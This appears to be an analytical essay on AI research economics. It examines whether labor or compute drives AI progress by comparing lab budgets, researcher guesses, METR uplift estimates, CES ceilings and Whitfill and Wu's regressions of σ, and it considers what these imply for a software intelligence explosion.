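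The commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times as much research from twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times as much from twice as many chips. These guesses imply exponents of log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 for labor and log₂ 1.18 = 0.24 for compute, a ratio of about 2.5. If the exponents are scaled to sum to 1, labor's is 0.71. The commenter also estimated that Anthropic spent 28 cents on wages for every dollar it spent on research compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, a laboratory that minimizes its costs at competitive prices spends on labor and compute in proportion to their exponents. The ratio of labor's exponent to compute's should therefore equal the ratio of wages to compute spending, but it is about 9 times as large.

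If the guesses are right, the last dollar Anthropic spends on researchers buys nine times as much research as the last dollar it spends on chips. It could do 57% more research on the same budget by more than tripling its research staff and giving up almost two-thirds of its research compute. Managers would probably notice if they were missing out on that much research. If the budget reflects the true weights, doubling the researchers would raise output by 13% and doubling the chips would raise it by 56%, which is nearly the reverse of what the guesses imply.

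The commenter suspected that one of the assumptions behind the comparison was false. Which assumption is false matters a great deal for automation. With compute fixed, 900 times the labor raises research input about 125-fold if labor's exponent is 0.71, but only 4.4-fold if it is 0.22, which is labor's share of the budget in the commenter's estimate.

### How much of the gap is measurement

In his reply, Whitfill used OpenAI's 2024 spending on salaries and research compute, which he considered better data. The ratio of salaries to research compute was 0.7, which reduces the gap from 9 to 3.5. Under other defensible readings of OpenAI's accounts, labor's share ranges from 0.16 to 0.47, which puts the gap between about 3 and 13.

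The guesses about output are just as uncertain. Someone who expected doubling the staff to produce 1.4 times the research, and doubling the chips to produce 1.25 times, would seem to almost agree with the commenter. But the ratio of exponents would then be 1.5 instead of 2.5, and the gap with OpenAI's budget would be about 2.

The wider conflict also comes partly from comparing different kinds of labor. A laboratory's payroll buys headcount, for which Greenblatt's exponent is 0.42 instead of 0.6. The ratio of that exponent to his compute exponent is 1.05, only 1.5 times OpenAI's spending ratio. Another reader of the forum post similarly objected that faster or more capable labor might replace compute even if a larger staff can't, and that companies' budgets show little about the value of such labor because they can buy very little of it. Whitfill agreed that he and Wu had treated all labor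 as the same.

A third reader pointed out that Whitfill and Wu's method implied OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was worth about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill answered that an undercount by a constant factor wouldn't bias their estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, as long as it was unrelated to the relative price of labor and compute. They had estimated σ from how the mix of inputs changed with prices, and a constant error changes only the intercept of that regression. But the intercept also contains the weight on compute, so the defense holds for σ but not for α, which depends on the level of spending. Whitfill added that the discrepancy should still make readers less certain of the estimates.

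### Costs that pay leaves out

The commenter suggested that the main burden of adding a researcher might be the onboarding and management capacity required, rather than pay. This would affect OpenAI and Anthropic most because both have grown so fast since 2021. Managers would then stop hiring while another researcher was still worth far more than his or her pay, and labor's share of spending would understate α.

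Onboarding is expensive at this pace of growth, but a one-time cost can explain only a little of the gap. Ho and Whitfill's figure for the growth of OpenAI's staff, 0.85 a year, implies that more than half the people there at any time arrived in the previous year. If training a new hire takes colleagues' time worth a year's pay, and the hire stays for three years, each researcher costs a third more per year than the payroll shows. Closing the whole gap requires a cost of nine times pay, or 3.5 times if OpenAI's ratio is the right one. A lasting limit, such as the number of projects that a few research leaders can direct, would have to account for most of the gap.

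Whitfill accepted this objection. He replied that costs might not rise in proportion to staff, that adjustment costs might have mattered only from 2021 to 2024, and that both would bias the estimate of σ. He thought including earlier staff numbers in the regression could partly correct for this.

If onboarding explains the gap, the researchers' higher exponent is the better guide to automation, because a lab with one AI system that can do research can run more copies without training each from scratch. If research leaders' limited attention explains it, AI labor avoids that limit only when AI systems can also do the leaders' work.

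Scarce talent has a similar effect. A lab that wants more researchers may have to offer higher pay, and its current staff will expect the same. If a 10% raise attracts 10% more researchers, payroll rises by 21%, so the additional researchers cost the lab about twice their own pay. This would cut the gap roughly in half and raise the α that fits the budget.

But scarcity can also mean that the next candidates are worse than a laboratory's current researchers. Doubling the staff might then yield much less than 1.5 times the research, and buying chips would be sensible. The commenter's guess could still hold if the added researchers were as good as the current ones, as copies of a capable AI system might be. The exponent implied by budgets would then apply to the people a laboratory can actually hire, and the one implied by the guess to the labor that automation might add.

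The effect of stock pay is harder to assess. The commenter noted that AI companies pay mainly in equity, which is worth hundreds of times more than in 2017. Adding stock to OpenAI's salaries would multiply its labor costs by 2.5, raising its ratio from 0.7 to 1.75 and almost closing the gap, but that estimate probably overstates labor costs and understates compute. The same correction would raise the 0.28 ratio to 0.7 if that figure also counted only salaries.

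The cost-share rule should count a researcher's stock at the value managers expected when they granted it, because the hiring decision reflected that value. If a laboratory granted $1 million in stock that is now worth $20 million, counting the full $20 million would overstate labor's weight. However, nobody outside the companies knows what managers thought their stock was worth.

### Compute that buys more than research

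A lab may buy chips for reasons other than this year's research. The commenter mentioned that compute has earned AI companies revenue since the launch of ChatGPT, and that a company might stockpile it to prepare for automated research. In either case, some of the spending recorded as research compute serves another purpose, so compute's share of the budget overstates its Cobb-Douglas exponent.

Other purposes would have to account for 89% of Anthropic's research compute to explain the whole gap on their own, or 71% if its spending ratio matched OpenAI's. Both shares are implausibly high. A smaller share is likely, because a company can move chips between research and customers as demand changes, so one that buys chips partly in case customer demand rises will buy more than research alone would justify.

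Stockpiling also makes budgets less reliable as evidence about the present. Managers who expect a large supply of automated researchers next year have a reason to buy experiment compute now, because each chip will be worth more when there is more labor to use it. Their spending would then reflect the mix of labor and compute they expect to need after automation, so it would overstate compute's exponent for the current staff, even if every chip eventually ran experiments.

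The prices labs pay for compute also complicate the comparison. Some growth in compute came through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and the commenter doubted that these reflect purchases at market prices. If an investor requires a company to spend the money on the investor's chips, managers can't use it for salaries, and the budget reflects the investor's preferences as well as theirs. Whitfill said labs might also get bulk discounts. If additional chips cost a lab half the average price, its total bill overstates compute's exponent, and correcting for this would halve the gap. Whitfill said that data on how Nvidia discounts large orders would help.

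A chip shortage has the opposite effect, and correcting the budget for it would lower α and widen the gap between the budget and researchers' estimates. An analyst who thinks AI companies have been short of chips for years therefore needs even stronger labor-side explanations for it, or has to conclude that the researchers are wrong.

### Researchers who misjudge their dependence on compute

The researchers' estimates could be the main source of error. The guess of 1.18, like the poll answers about extra compute, may describe only the near term, before a laboratory starts experiments that nobody had considered because they were too expensive. The guess would then be too low for the long run, which would make α too high.

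Technical staff can badly misjudge their own productivity. In an early 2025 METR trial, open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them about 20% slower. Their estimates were too high by a factor of roughly 1.5, as large as the effect the commenter attributed to doubling the research staff. Kwa (2026), whose analysis of AI assistance at Anthropic draws on this trial, attributes part of the error to the developers' inexperience with AI. Researchers have more experience with limited compute, so they may judge its effects better, but nobody has checked their guesses against results.

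Managers can be wrong too. They see more of the lab than individual researchers do, but they can't observe how research would have gone with a different budget. Competitors' purchases may influence them more than any estimate of marginal returns.

The table shows how large each error would have to be to account for the whole gap.

| Explanation | Spending ratio 0.28 | Spending ratio 0.7 | Effect on α |
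|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers cost more than their recorded pay | 9 times as much | 3.5 times as much | Budgets put it too low |
| Research compute serves other purposes | 89% of it | 71% of it | Budgets put it too low |
| Guesses about output are wrong | Doubling staff adds 13%, doubling chips adds 56% | Doubling staff adds 26%, doubling chips adds 40% | Guesses put it too high |

It is hard to believe that any one of these errors explains the whole gap, except perhaps the wrong guesses at the 0.7 ratio, but the errors multiply. If researchers cost twice their recorded pay and half of research compute serves other purposes, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4. That eliminates it at OpenAI's spending ratio and leaves a factor of about 2 at the commenter's. Most of the plausible corrections to the budgets raise α, so a labor share of 0.2 to 0.3 is more likely too low than too high. But the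 guess of 0.71 comes from one person, and it is too high if that person underestimated the value of compute. A value near the middle fits both kinds of evidence if each has moderate errors, though the size of those errors is a matter of opinion.

### What AI assistance has done so far

AI systems already do some of the work in AI laboratories, which offers a way around both budgets and guesses. If AI multiplies research labor by a known factor m and research speeds up by a known factor while compute stays the same, then

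α = ln(research speed-up) / ln(m).

The best-known candidate for m is the uplift of about 2.8 that METR calculated from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa treats coding and other work as inputs to a Cobb-Douglas function for the researcher's own job and assumes that coding took half of working time before AI, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The weight of one half on coding is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 with a weight of 30% and 4.3 with a weight of 70%. Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2 with the weight still at one half.

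Other corrections lower the estimate. AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, such as code for large experiments, than with routine scripts. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by a central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Researchers also use AI to produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies and a rewrite of a project's whole statistical method for one check.

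Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks he relies too heavily on one measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. Under Kwa's formula, that is an uplift of about 1.6. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55. Anthropic's employees reported a median of 4 in a survey, but Favaro and Clark, who published the eightfold figure, think that the eightfold figure overstates the real productivity gain and that the survey result is probably inflated too.

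Evidence from OpenAI has similar limits. Epoch AI examined contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and found a small but growing fraction of days on which one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats these time-savings estimates as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

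### Why the speed-ups don't fix α

The other quantity in the formula is how much research has sped up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, described AI's effect on the company's overall pace of AI progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling. It also described the speedup as concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment.

Kwa sees no contradiction between this and an uplift above 2, because research also depends on compute. He uses exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, which he attributes to Greenblatt. These give labor slightly less weight than Greenblatt's earlier 0.6 and 0.4. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of about 3.5. The calculation shows that both figures can be true, but it isn't evidence for 0.55, because Kwa assumed that value.

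The next table reverses the calculation. Its last column shows the α at which each uplift would double the speed of research. A speed-up well short of double implies a lower α.

| Basis for the uplift | Uplift | Speed-up at α = ⅓ | Speed-up at α = 0.71 | α that gives a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence outside guess | 1.55 | 1.2 | 1.4 | None below 1 |
| Code output in the first quarter of 2026 (5.8-fold) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.79 |
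| Code output in the second quarter (8-fold) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| Employees' own reports | 4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.50 |

If employees' reports are accurate, Anthropic's statement rules out a labor exponent (α) of 0.5 or more. If the outside guess is accurate, the statement rules out nothing, since even α = 1 would produce a speed-up of only 1.55. The first-quarter figure, which best fits the date of the system card, excludes only exponents of about 0.8 and above. A speed-up of exactly 1.5 would imply α = 0.39 with an uplift of 2.8 and α = 0.93 with an uplift of 1.55. Uncertainty about how much labor AI has added is therefore enough to span almost the whole disputed range of α.

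Automation is also still partial, so the tasks people do limit m. A modest speed-up could equally mean that research needs compute or that it needs human judgment, and code output doesn't show which. Kwa adds that if the uplift is concentrated in jobs other than research, research has accelerated less than his figures imply.

"Overall pace of AI progress" is also broader than research speed because it includes gains from larger training runs, which more labor doesn't produce. If software accounts for half of progress, as Forethought assumes, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Even the employees' fourfold uplift would fall short of that with any labor exponent below 0.79. Redwood Research estimates that a real fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, the same uplift would make research 2.1 times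 as fast. The two figures are compatible if about a third of progress comes from sources that labor doesn't accelerate.

Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its statement. If the company used an assumed exponent to convert reports of staff productivity into an estimate of progress, inferring α from that estimate would only recover the assumed value.

The most serious obstacle may be that compute has grown at the same time. Kwa estimates that it is now tripling every year. If experiment compute triples while AI makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, research input rises about 2.9-fold whether α is 0.55 or ⅓.

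### Agents that reach only the easier ideas

A further problem is that AI labor may not behave like additional human labor. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can eventually reach every apple, while AI agents pick faster but reach only the lower branches. If h is the share of ideas within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find ideas, then

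ideas left = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−h) · e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term covers the low branches, where both people and agents search, and the second covers the high branches, where only people do. Suppose h is ½ and people have worked alone until now. A very large agent workforce can find half of the remaining ideas, but doubling that workforce adds almost nothing. When people resume searching, they find the same fraction of the remaining ideas per dollar as before. A new generation of agents therefore produces a jump in progress rather than a permanently faster pace, until a better model can reach higher branches.

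When Cunningham and Shetty combine this model with Jones's law of motion, human effort has a constant exponent and agent effort has a declining one, so no fixed α could describe the agents' labor. A lab would find a high exponent if it measured the agents' effect in the first week after a release, but might find one close to zero three months later. Neither result would show how much research depends on compute, because the model leaves out experiments.

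The evidence for the model comes largely from public optimization projects. In one competition, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method developed in the project, reduced the time by 21%. Two improvements from AI systems reduced it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents on such problems, as of March 2026, at roughly a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another, and they stress that running an agent twice doesn't double that value.

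One of their examples also shows how compute limits the number of experiments. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent look for ways to train a small model faster on a single chip. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11%. At roughly five minutes per run, 700 runs take about 58 hours, so the chip must have been busy nearly all the time. More agents could have chosen better changes, but they could not have tested many more on the same chip.

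### Experiments that would separate labor from compute

A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by deliberately changing one input, for example by assigning compute budgets at random, as Ho and Whitfill propose. Random assignment matters because good researchers tend to get more compute. In ordinary data, this makes either the chips or the researchers look more productive than they are.

The two sides predict different results for a group with ten times the compute. The commenter's exponents imply that it would make 1.7 times as much progress, while exponents that have the same sum but match the 0.28 spending ratio imply 4.4 times as much. A result near 1.7 would favor a high α, and a result near 4.4 would favor a low one. The laboratory would also have to vary the number of researchers to calculate α itself, because a small benefit from compute could mean either that labor matters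 more or that research has low returns to both inputs.

The experiment needs far fewer groups if the budgets differ widely. Research results vary a lot between groups, so suppose a typical group's output differs from the average by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. Distinguishing the two predictions with reasonable reliability would then take about 18 groups at each budget if one budget were ten times the other, and about 200 at each if it were only twice the other.

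Several details of the design could bias the answer:

- Groups with small budgets could copy what groups with large budgets discover. Compute would then look less important than it is, so the groups need to work separately.
- A short trial would catch researchers before they had adapted to their new budgets.
- If the laboratory judged discoveries only on small models, large experiments would have little chance to show their value, and the estimate of α would be too high.

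Ho and Whitfill's other test bears on the last problem. It examines how well algorithms from small training runs work in large ones. A high α is plausible if the ranking of methods rarely changes with scale. Frequent changes would make small experiments a poor substitute for large ones, so α should then be lower, at least for research at the frontier.

They also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. A lab could test this by training old and new algorithms on the same data. If data explains most of the progress, they would think a software intelligence explosion less likely. The implications for α depend on how labs improve their data. Having AI systems generate and filter data takes a lot of compute, while deciding what to collect is mostly labor.

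Existing records could provide evidence that is weaker but easier to get. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software progress comes mainly from laboratories with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. If researchers kept making discoveries after moving to a laboratory with fewer chips, that would be evidence for a high α. However, the researchers who move aren't a random sample, because people rarely move to a place where they expect to be unable to work.

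A trial with AI agents could vary the amount of labor far more than a lab could with people. It could run one agent or a hundred on the same problem at several compute budgets, and count the chips that run the agents separately from those that run the experiments. Every run would have to start from the same version of the software, since agents find less to improve where others have already searched. If a hundred agents achieved little more than one, they might lack the compute for more experiments, or they might have run out of ideas they were able to find. Giving them more compute for experiments would distinguish the two, because it would fix only the first problem.

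## Whether the exponent stays fixed as AI labor grows

Polls, budgets and experiments can measure α only near the mix of labor and compute that laboratories have now. Cobb-Douglas applies the same exponent far outside that range. For a laboratory with 900 times the labor and the same chips, it gives 30 times the research input at α = 0.5. A more general rule, the CES function, lets labor's exponent change as labor becomes abundant, and under some versions most of that 30-fold gain disappears.

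### The CES function

CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. Choose units in which labor and compute both equal 1 today, and write α₀ for labor's weight. Then

R = [α₀ · L^ρ + (1−α₀) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1, R is a weighted sum, and a laboratory could swap researchers for chips at a constant rate. As ρ becomes very negative, R approaches whichever input is smaller, so extra labor adds nothing once compute is the smaller input. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Economists often report σ = 1/(1−ρ) instead, which equals 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Labor and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

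Labor's effective exponent is the percentage rise in R from a 1% rise in labor. Differentiating ln R with respect to ln L gives

effective exponent = α₀ · L^ρ / [α₀ · L^ρ + (1−α₀) · C^ρ].

At today's inputs, the exponent on labor equals α₀. If labor grows by a factor of m while compute stays the same, L^ρ becomes m^ρ, which remains 1 only if ρ = 0. Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) is therefore the only CES function with a fixed exponent. As labor grows, the exponent falls toward 0 if ρ is negative and rises toward 1 if ρ is positive.

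The table starts from equal weights (α₀ = 0.5) and holds compute fixed.

| Labor multiplied by | Labor's exponent, ρ = −0.2 | Research input, ρ = −0.2 | Labor's exponent, ρ = −0.4 | Research input, ρ = −0.4 | Research input, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 6.0 | 0.14 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 900 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.06 | 4.8 | 30 |

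At ten times the labor, the three rules give results close enough that they would be hard to distinguish in a trial. At 900 times the labor, Cobb-Douglas gives six times as much research input as ρ = −0.4. Doubling labor again would increase research input by 41% under Cobb-Douglas but only about 4% at ρ = −0.4.

A single exponent fitted to the whole 900-fold increase would be 0.34 at ρ = −0.2 and 0.23 at ρ = −0.4, starting from equal weights. For a change this large, lowering ρ from 0 (Cobb-Douglas) to −0.2 therefore reduces the expected gain from full automation about as much as keeping Cobb-Douglas and lowering the exponent from ½ to Ho and Whitfill's ⅓.

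### A ceiling on research with fixed compute

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and the labor term drops out of the formula. With compute fixed, research input can never exceed

(1−α₀)^(1/ρ)

times its present level. At α₀ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, this is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7. The next table gives the ceiling for other values.

| ρ | σ | α₀ = ⅓ | α₀ = 0.5 | α₀ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
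| −1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.6 | 32 | 98 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 15 | 102 | 450 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 58 | 1,024 | 9,500 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None | None |

Labor's weight still matters under CES. Raising it from ⅓ to 0.6 raises the ceiling on research input 3.6-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 13-fold at ρ = −0.2. If the parallelization penalty applies to all research input, the ceiling on the pace of progress is lower than the ceiling on research input. With λ = 0.6, a ceiling of 5.7 on research input becomes 2.8 on the pace, and a ceiling of 32 becomes 8.

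How much labor a laboratory needs to get near the ceiling also depends on ρ. With equal weights, it reaches half the ceiling at about 17 times today's labor if ρ is −0.4, but at about 14,000 times if ρ is −0.2. With ρ at −0.2, a laboratory could automate all its research and still be far from the ceiling.

The weight α₀ describes the laboratory's current position, so a modeler can't set it to ½ just for convenience. If ρ is −0.4 and the weights are equal today, a laboratory with today's compute but 1/900 of today's staff would do 1/187 as much research as today's laboratory. Labor would be so scarce there that its exponent would be 0.94, and adding labor alone could raise output to a ceiling more than 1,000 times its current level. An economist working there who assumed equal weights would put that ceiling at 5.7 times current output, far below what today's laboratory produces.

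The cost-share rule can help estimate α₀, because labor's share of spending matches the effective exponent at the current mix of inputs whatever ρ is. For the same reason, one year's budget can't be used to estimate ρ.

### The argument from manufacturing

In Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson examines the case for a low ceiling. A skeptic could accept that better thinking improves experiments, but argue that once those improvements have been made, additional researchers add nothing. Progress would then slow because each new idea takes more experiments than the last.

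Epoch AI put this argument in terms of σ. It knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it pointed to other industries, where labor and capital are commonly complements. For example, the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated σ at 0.7 for American manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that, with this value, a software-only singularity would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which with equal weights limits research to about six times its present pace. Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch AI had calculated the tenfold figure, and this ceiling is his attempt to reconstruct it. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100 times the present pace.

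Davidson has several objections to using these numbers for AI research. The studies behind them typically observe a ratio of labor to capital that varies by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists favor it largely for its convenient theoretical properties. Cobb-Douglas is also untested over that range, so there is as good a reason to distrust it as to distrust a ceiling calculated from manufacturing data.

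He also argues that substitution gets easier with time. Most studies measure changes in output within a year or so, and studies over longer periods tend to find a higher ρ. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms short of capital eventually invent production methods that need less of it, which would explain why Cobb-Douglas describes long-run growth well. A laboratory with millions of fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize its work in days or weeks. But the researchers would have to find out which new methods work, and if that takes experiments, the compute shortage slows the reorganization too.

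Davidson's extreme example of substitution comes from Ryan Greenblatt. With unlimited AI labor, AI systems could do a neural network's arithmetic themselves and so simulate an experiment without running it. Davidson presents this only as proof that no ceiling can hold in the limit. It has little practical relevance, because AI labor also runs on chips, and imitating the experiment would take far more computation than running it.

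Labor quality is a more serious problem for the manufacturing comparison. Factory data show the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, the median respondent thought progress would be 6.25 times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best, which is above the ceiling of 5.7. If the respondents are even roughly right, either ρ is higher than −0.4 or better judgment makes every experiment more valuable in a way that L doesn't capture.

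Davidson gives the most weight to two other considerations. First, AI could improve by several routes, such as better scaffolding, better data or extrapolation from small experiments, and a laboratory would choose the route least limited by compute, so research as a whole has a ceiling only if every route has one. Second, the ceilings seem too low. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labor could do, including stopping bad experiments early and optimizing every part of the software, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

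Inferring ρ from a maximum speed requires a value for labor's weight, which Davidson sets to 0.5 throughout and considers less important. At a weight of 0.6, the manufacturing value of ρ, −0.4, gives a maximum speed of 9.9, almost enough to pass his test. At a weight of ⅓, even a ρ of −0.2 fails, with a maximum speed of 7.6. His judgment about maximum speed therefore supports his range for ρ only if the two inputs have about equal weight today.

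Davidson also says that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That is true on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude, but with 900 times today's labor, research input is already 10 times today's level at ρ = −0.2 and 30 times at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times the labor, the figures are about 20 and 316.

Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that software progress will raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He thinks the manufacturing estimates would imply a much lower chance, though he isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome.

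### Prices and inputs at four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing estimate with one based on data from AI companies. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. That makes 25 company-years, but the main regressions report 27 observations.

The method uses changes in prices. If w is the cost of a researcher and q the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs under a CES function chooses

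ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/q) + a constant.

Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. At σ = 1, a lab doubles its compute per researcher, and labor's share of spending doesn't change. At σ = 2, it uses four times as much compute per researcher, and labor's share falls. At σ = 0, it keeps the same mix, and labor's share rises. The slope of a line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu fit a separate constant for each company, which removes permanent differences between companies.

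They estimate the formula above in two versions. The first uses the amount of research compute. The second replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute used for training. As models grow, each near-frontier experiment needs more compute, so a laboratory can buy many more chips without being able to run more of these experiments. Better software doesn't raise the number either, because it makes research compute and training compute more effective by the same factor.

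The table gives the estimates of σ. The first number in brackets is a standard error that allows for correlated errors within a company. The second comes from simulations that also account for uncertainty in the data.

| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34, 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18, 0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67, 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46, 0.57) |
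| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45, 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13, 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56, 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28, 0.42) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10, 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12, 0.16) |

The two main estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, imply very different returns to additional labor. With equal weights and fixed compute, 900 times the labor would raise research input about 300-fold at σ = 2.58. The model does not allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and at σ = 0 the additional labor would not raise research input at all.

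Both results come from the falling share of spending that goes to wages. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories shifted their spending toward it, as buyers do when one input easily replaces another. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to researchers because models grew faster than chip prices fell. If laboratories spent a larger share on experiments even as the price of experiments rose, they must have found them hard to replace.

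Whitfill and Wu say that every robustness check gives qualitatively similar results, but one check changes their raw-compute finding, making labor and compute complements instead of substitutes. When they adjust how they calculate compute prices, σ drops to 0.89, which is within about one standard error of 1, the value Cobb-Douglas requires. The estimate for 2020 onward is also consistent with 1. At σ = 0.89, 900 times the labor would raise research input about 15-fold.

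Something other than prices, such as better research tools, could also have raised both pay and compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu try to rule this out by using only the part of the price change predicted by local wages for skilled workers. The estimates become 2.77 with raw compute and 0.13 with near-frontier experiments, so the correction doesn't bring them closer together.

The largest weakness is the measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had a reported ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Their figure for research compute is therefore always one-third of their estimate of training compute, which they based on the models each company published. The pay figures are also uncertain, because most come from sources such as job postings and salary websites. Those for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018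 come from financial statements.

The fixed ratio weakens the near-frontier version most. Research compute is always one-third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. The regression therefore can't show whether labs ran fewer of these experiments as the price of each one rose, which is the response σ is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. The regression's close fit (98% of the variation explained) doesn't make the estimate more reliable, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

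The raw-compute estimate of σ may be too high. Laboratories greatly increased training compute during these years, partly because larger models worked better, but in the regression this increase can look like a response to cheaper chips.

Leaving out software improvements may also push the estimate of σ away from 1. If better software lets the same chips run more experiments, effective compute grew faster, and its price fell faster, than the data show. Suppose researchers became more expensive relative to chips by 0.3 a year in logarithms, and compute per researcher rose by 0.77, which gives a σ of 2.58. If software efficiency also tripled every year, both numbers would rise by 1.1, and σ would be 1.87/1.4, or about 1.3.

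Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. They consider the data for raw compute relatively better, but they also point out that adding training compute changed σ enormously, which shouldn't happen if the equation is correctly specified. They conclude that the prospects for an intelligence explosion depend heavily on whether progress needs experiments near the frontier or can come from smaller ones.

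History gives some evidence against the most pessimistic reading. Davidson argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. At σ = 0, it should have slowed even if the number of experiments stayed constant, as Whitfill and Wu assume, because improvements became harder to find and more staff couldn't have made up for the lack of additional experiments. A σ somewhat below 1 fits the record better, because staff growth could then have partly compensated.

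### Why some modelers keep Cobb-Douglas

Kwa keeps Cobb-Douglas in his forecast for METR because he expects the ratio of effective labor to compute to change only 10- to 100-fold. In simulations where AI automates 99% of AI research around 2034, the ratio stays close to its present level because compute grows about as fast as labor. The ratio changes most in the fastest simulations, where each human or AI coder has much less compute by 2030 than today.

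The defense is sound for his purpose. The next table sets labor's weight at 0.235, the midpoint of Kwa's range, and shows how much research input rises as labor grows relative to compute.

| Labor relative to compute | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 900 times | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

If labor grows tenfold relative to compute, Cobb-Douglas overstates research input by 7% at ρ = −0.15 and by 17% at ρ = −0.4. Errors of that size would hardly change a forecast in which rising compute contributes most of the growth. If labor grows a hundredfold relative to compute, the overstatements are 29% and 70%. Cobb-Douglas is harder to defend when compute stays fixed, because all the growth in labor then changes the ratio. Kwa describes most of his simplifications as conservative but says that using Cobb-Douglas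 shortens his timelines.

AI has so far had little effect on the ratio of research labor to experiment compute. Kwa calculated a 2.8-fold uplift from Anthropic's code output. With compute fixed, equal weights and ρ = −0.4, that uplift would reduce labor's exponent from 0.5 to 0.4, and growth in compute would have offset at least some of the reduction. Current data therefore come from a range where Cobb-Douglas and alternative models produce nearly the same results.

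The AI Futures Model uses a CES function. According to the METR note, the model's median value for ρ is −0.15, and its plausible range includes 0. When Kwa asked Lifland why the modelers hadn't used Cobb-Douglas, Lifland answered that it gives infinite progress if compute becomes infinite while labor stays constant, which he considered implausible.

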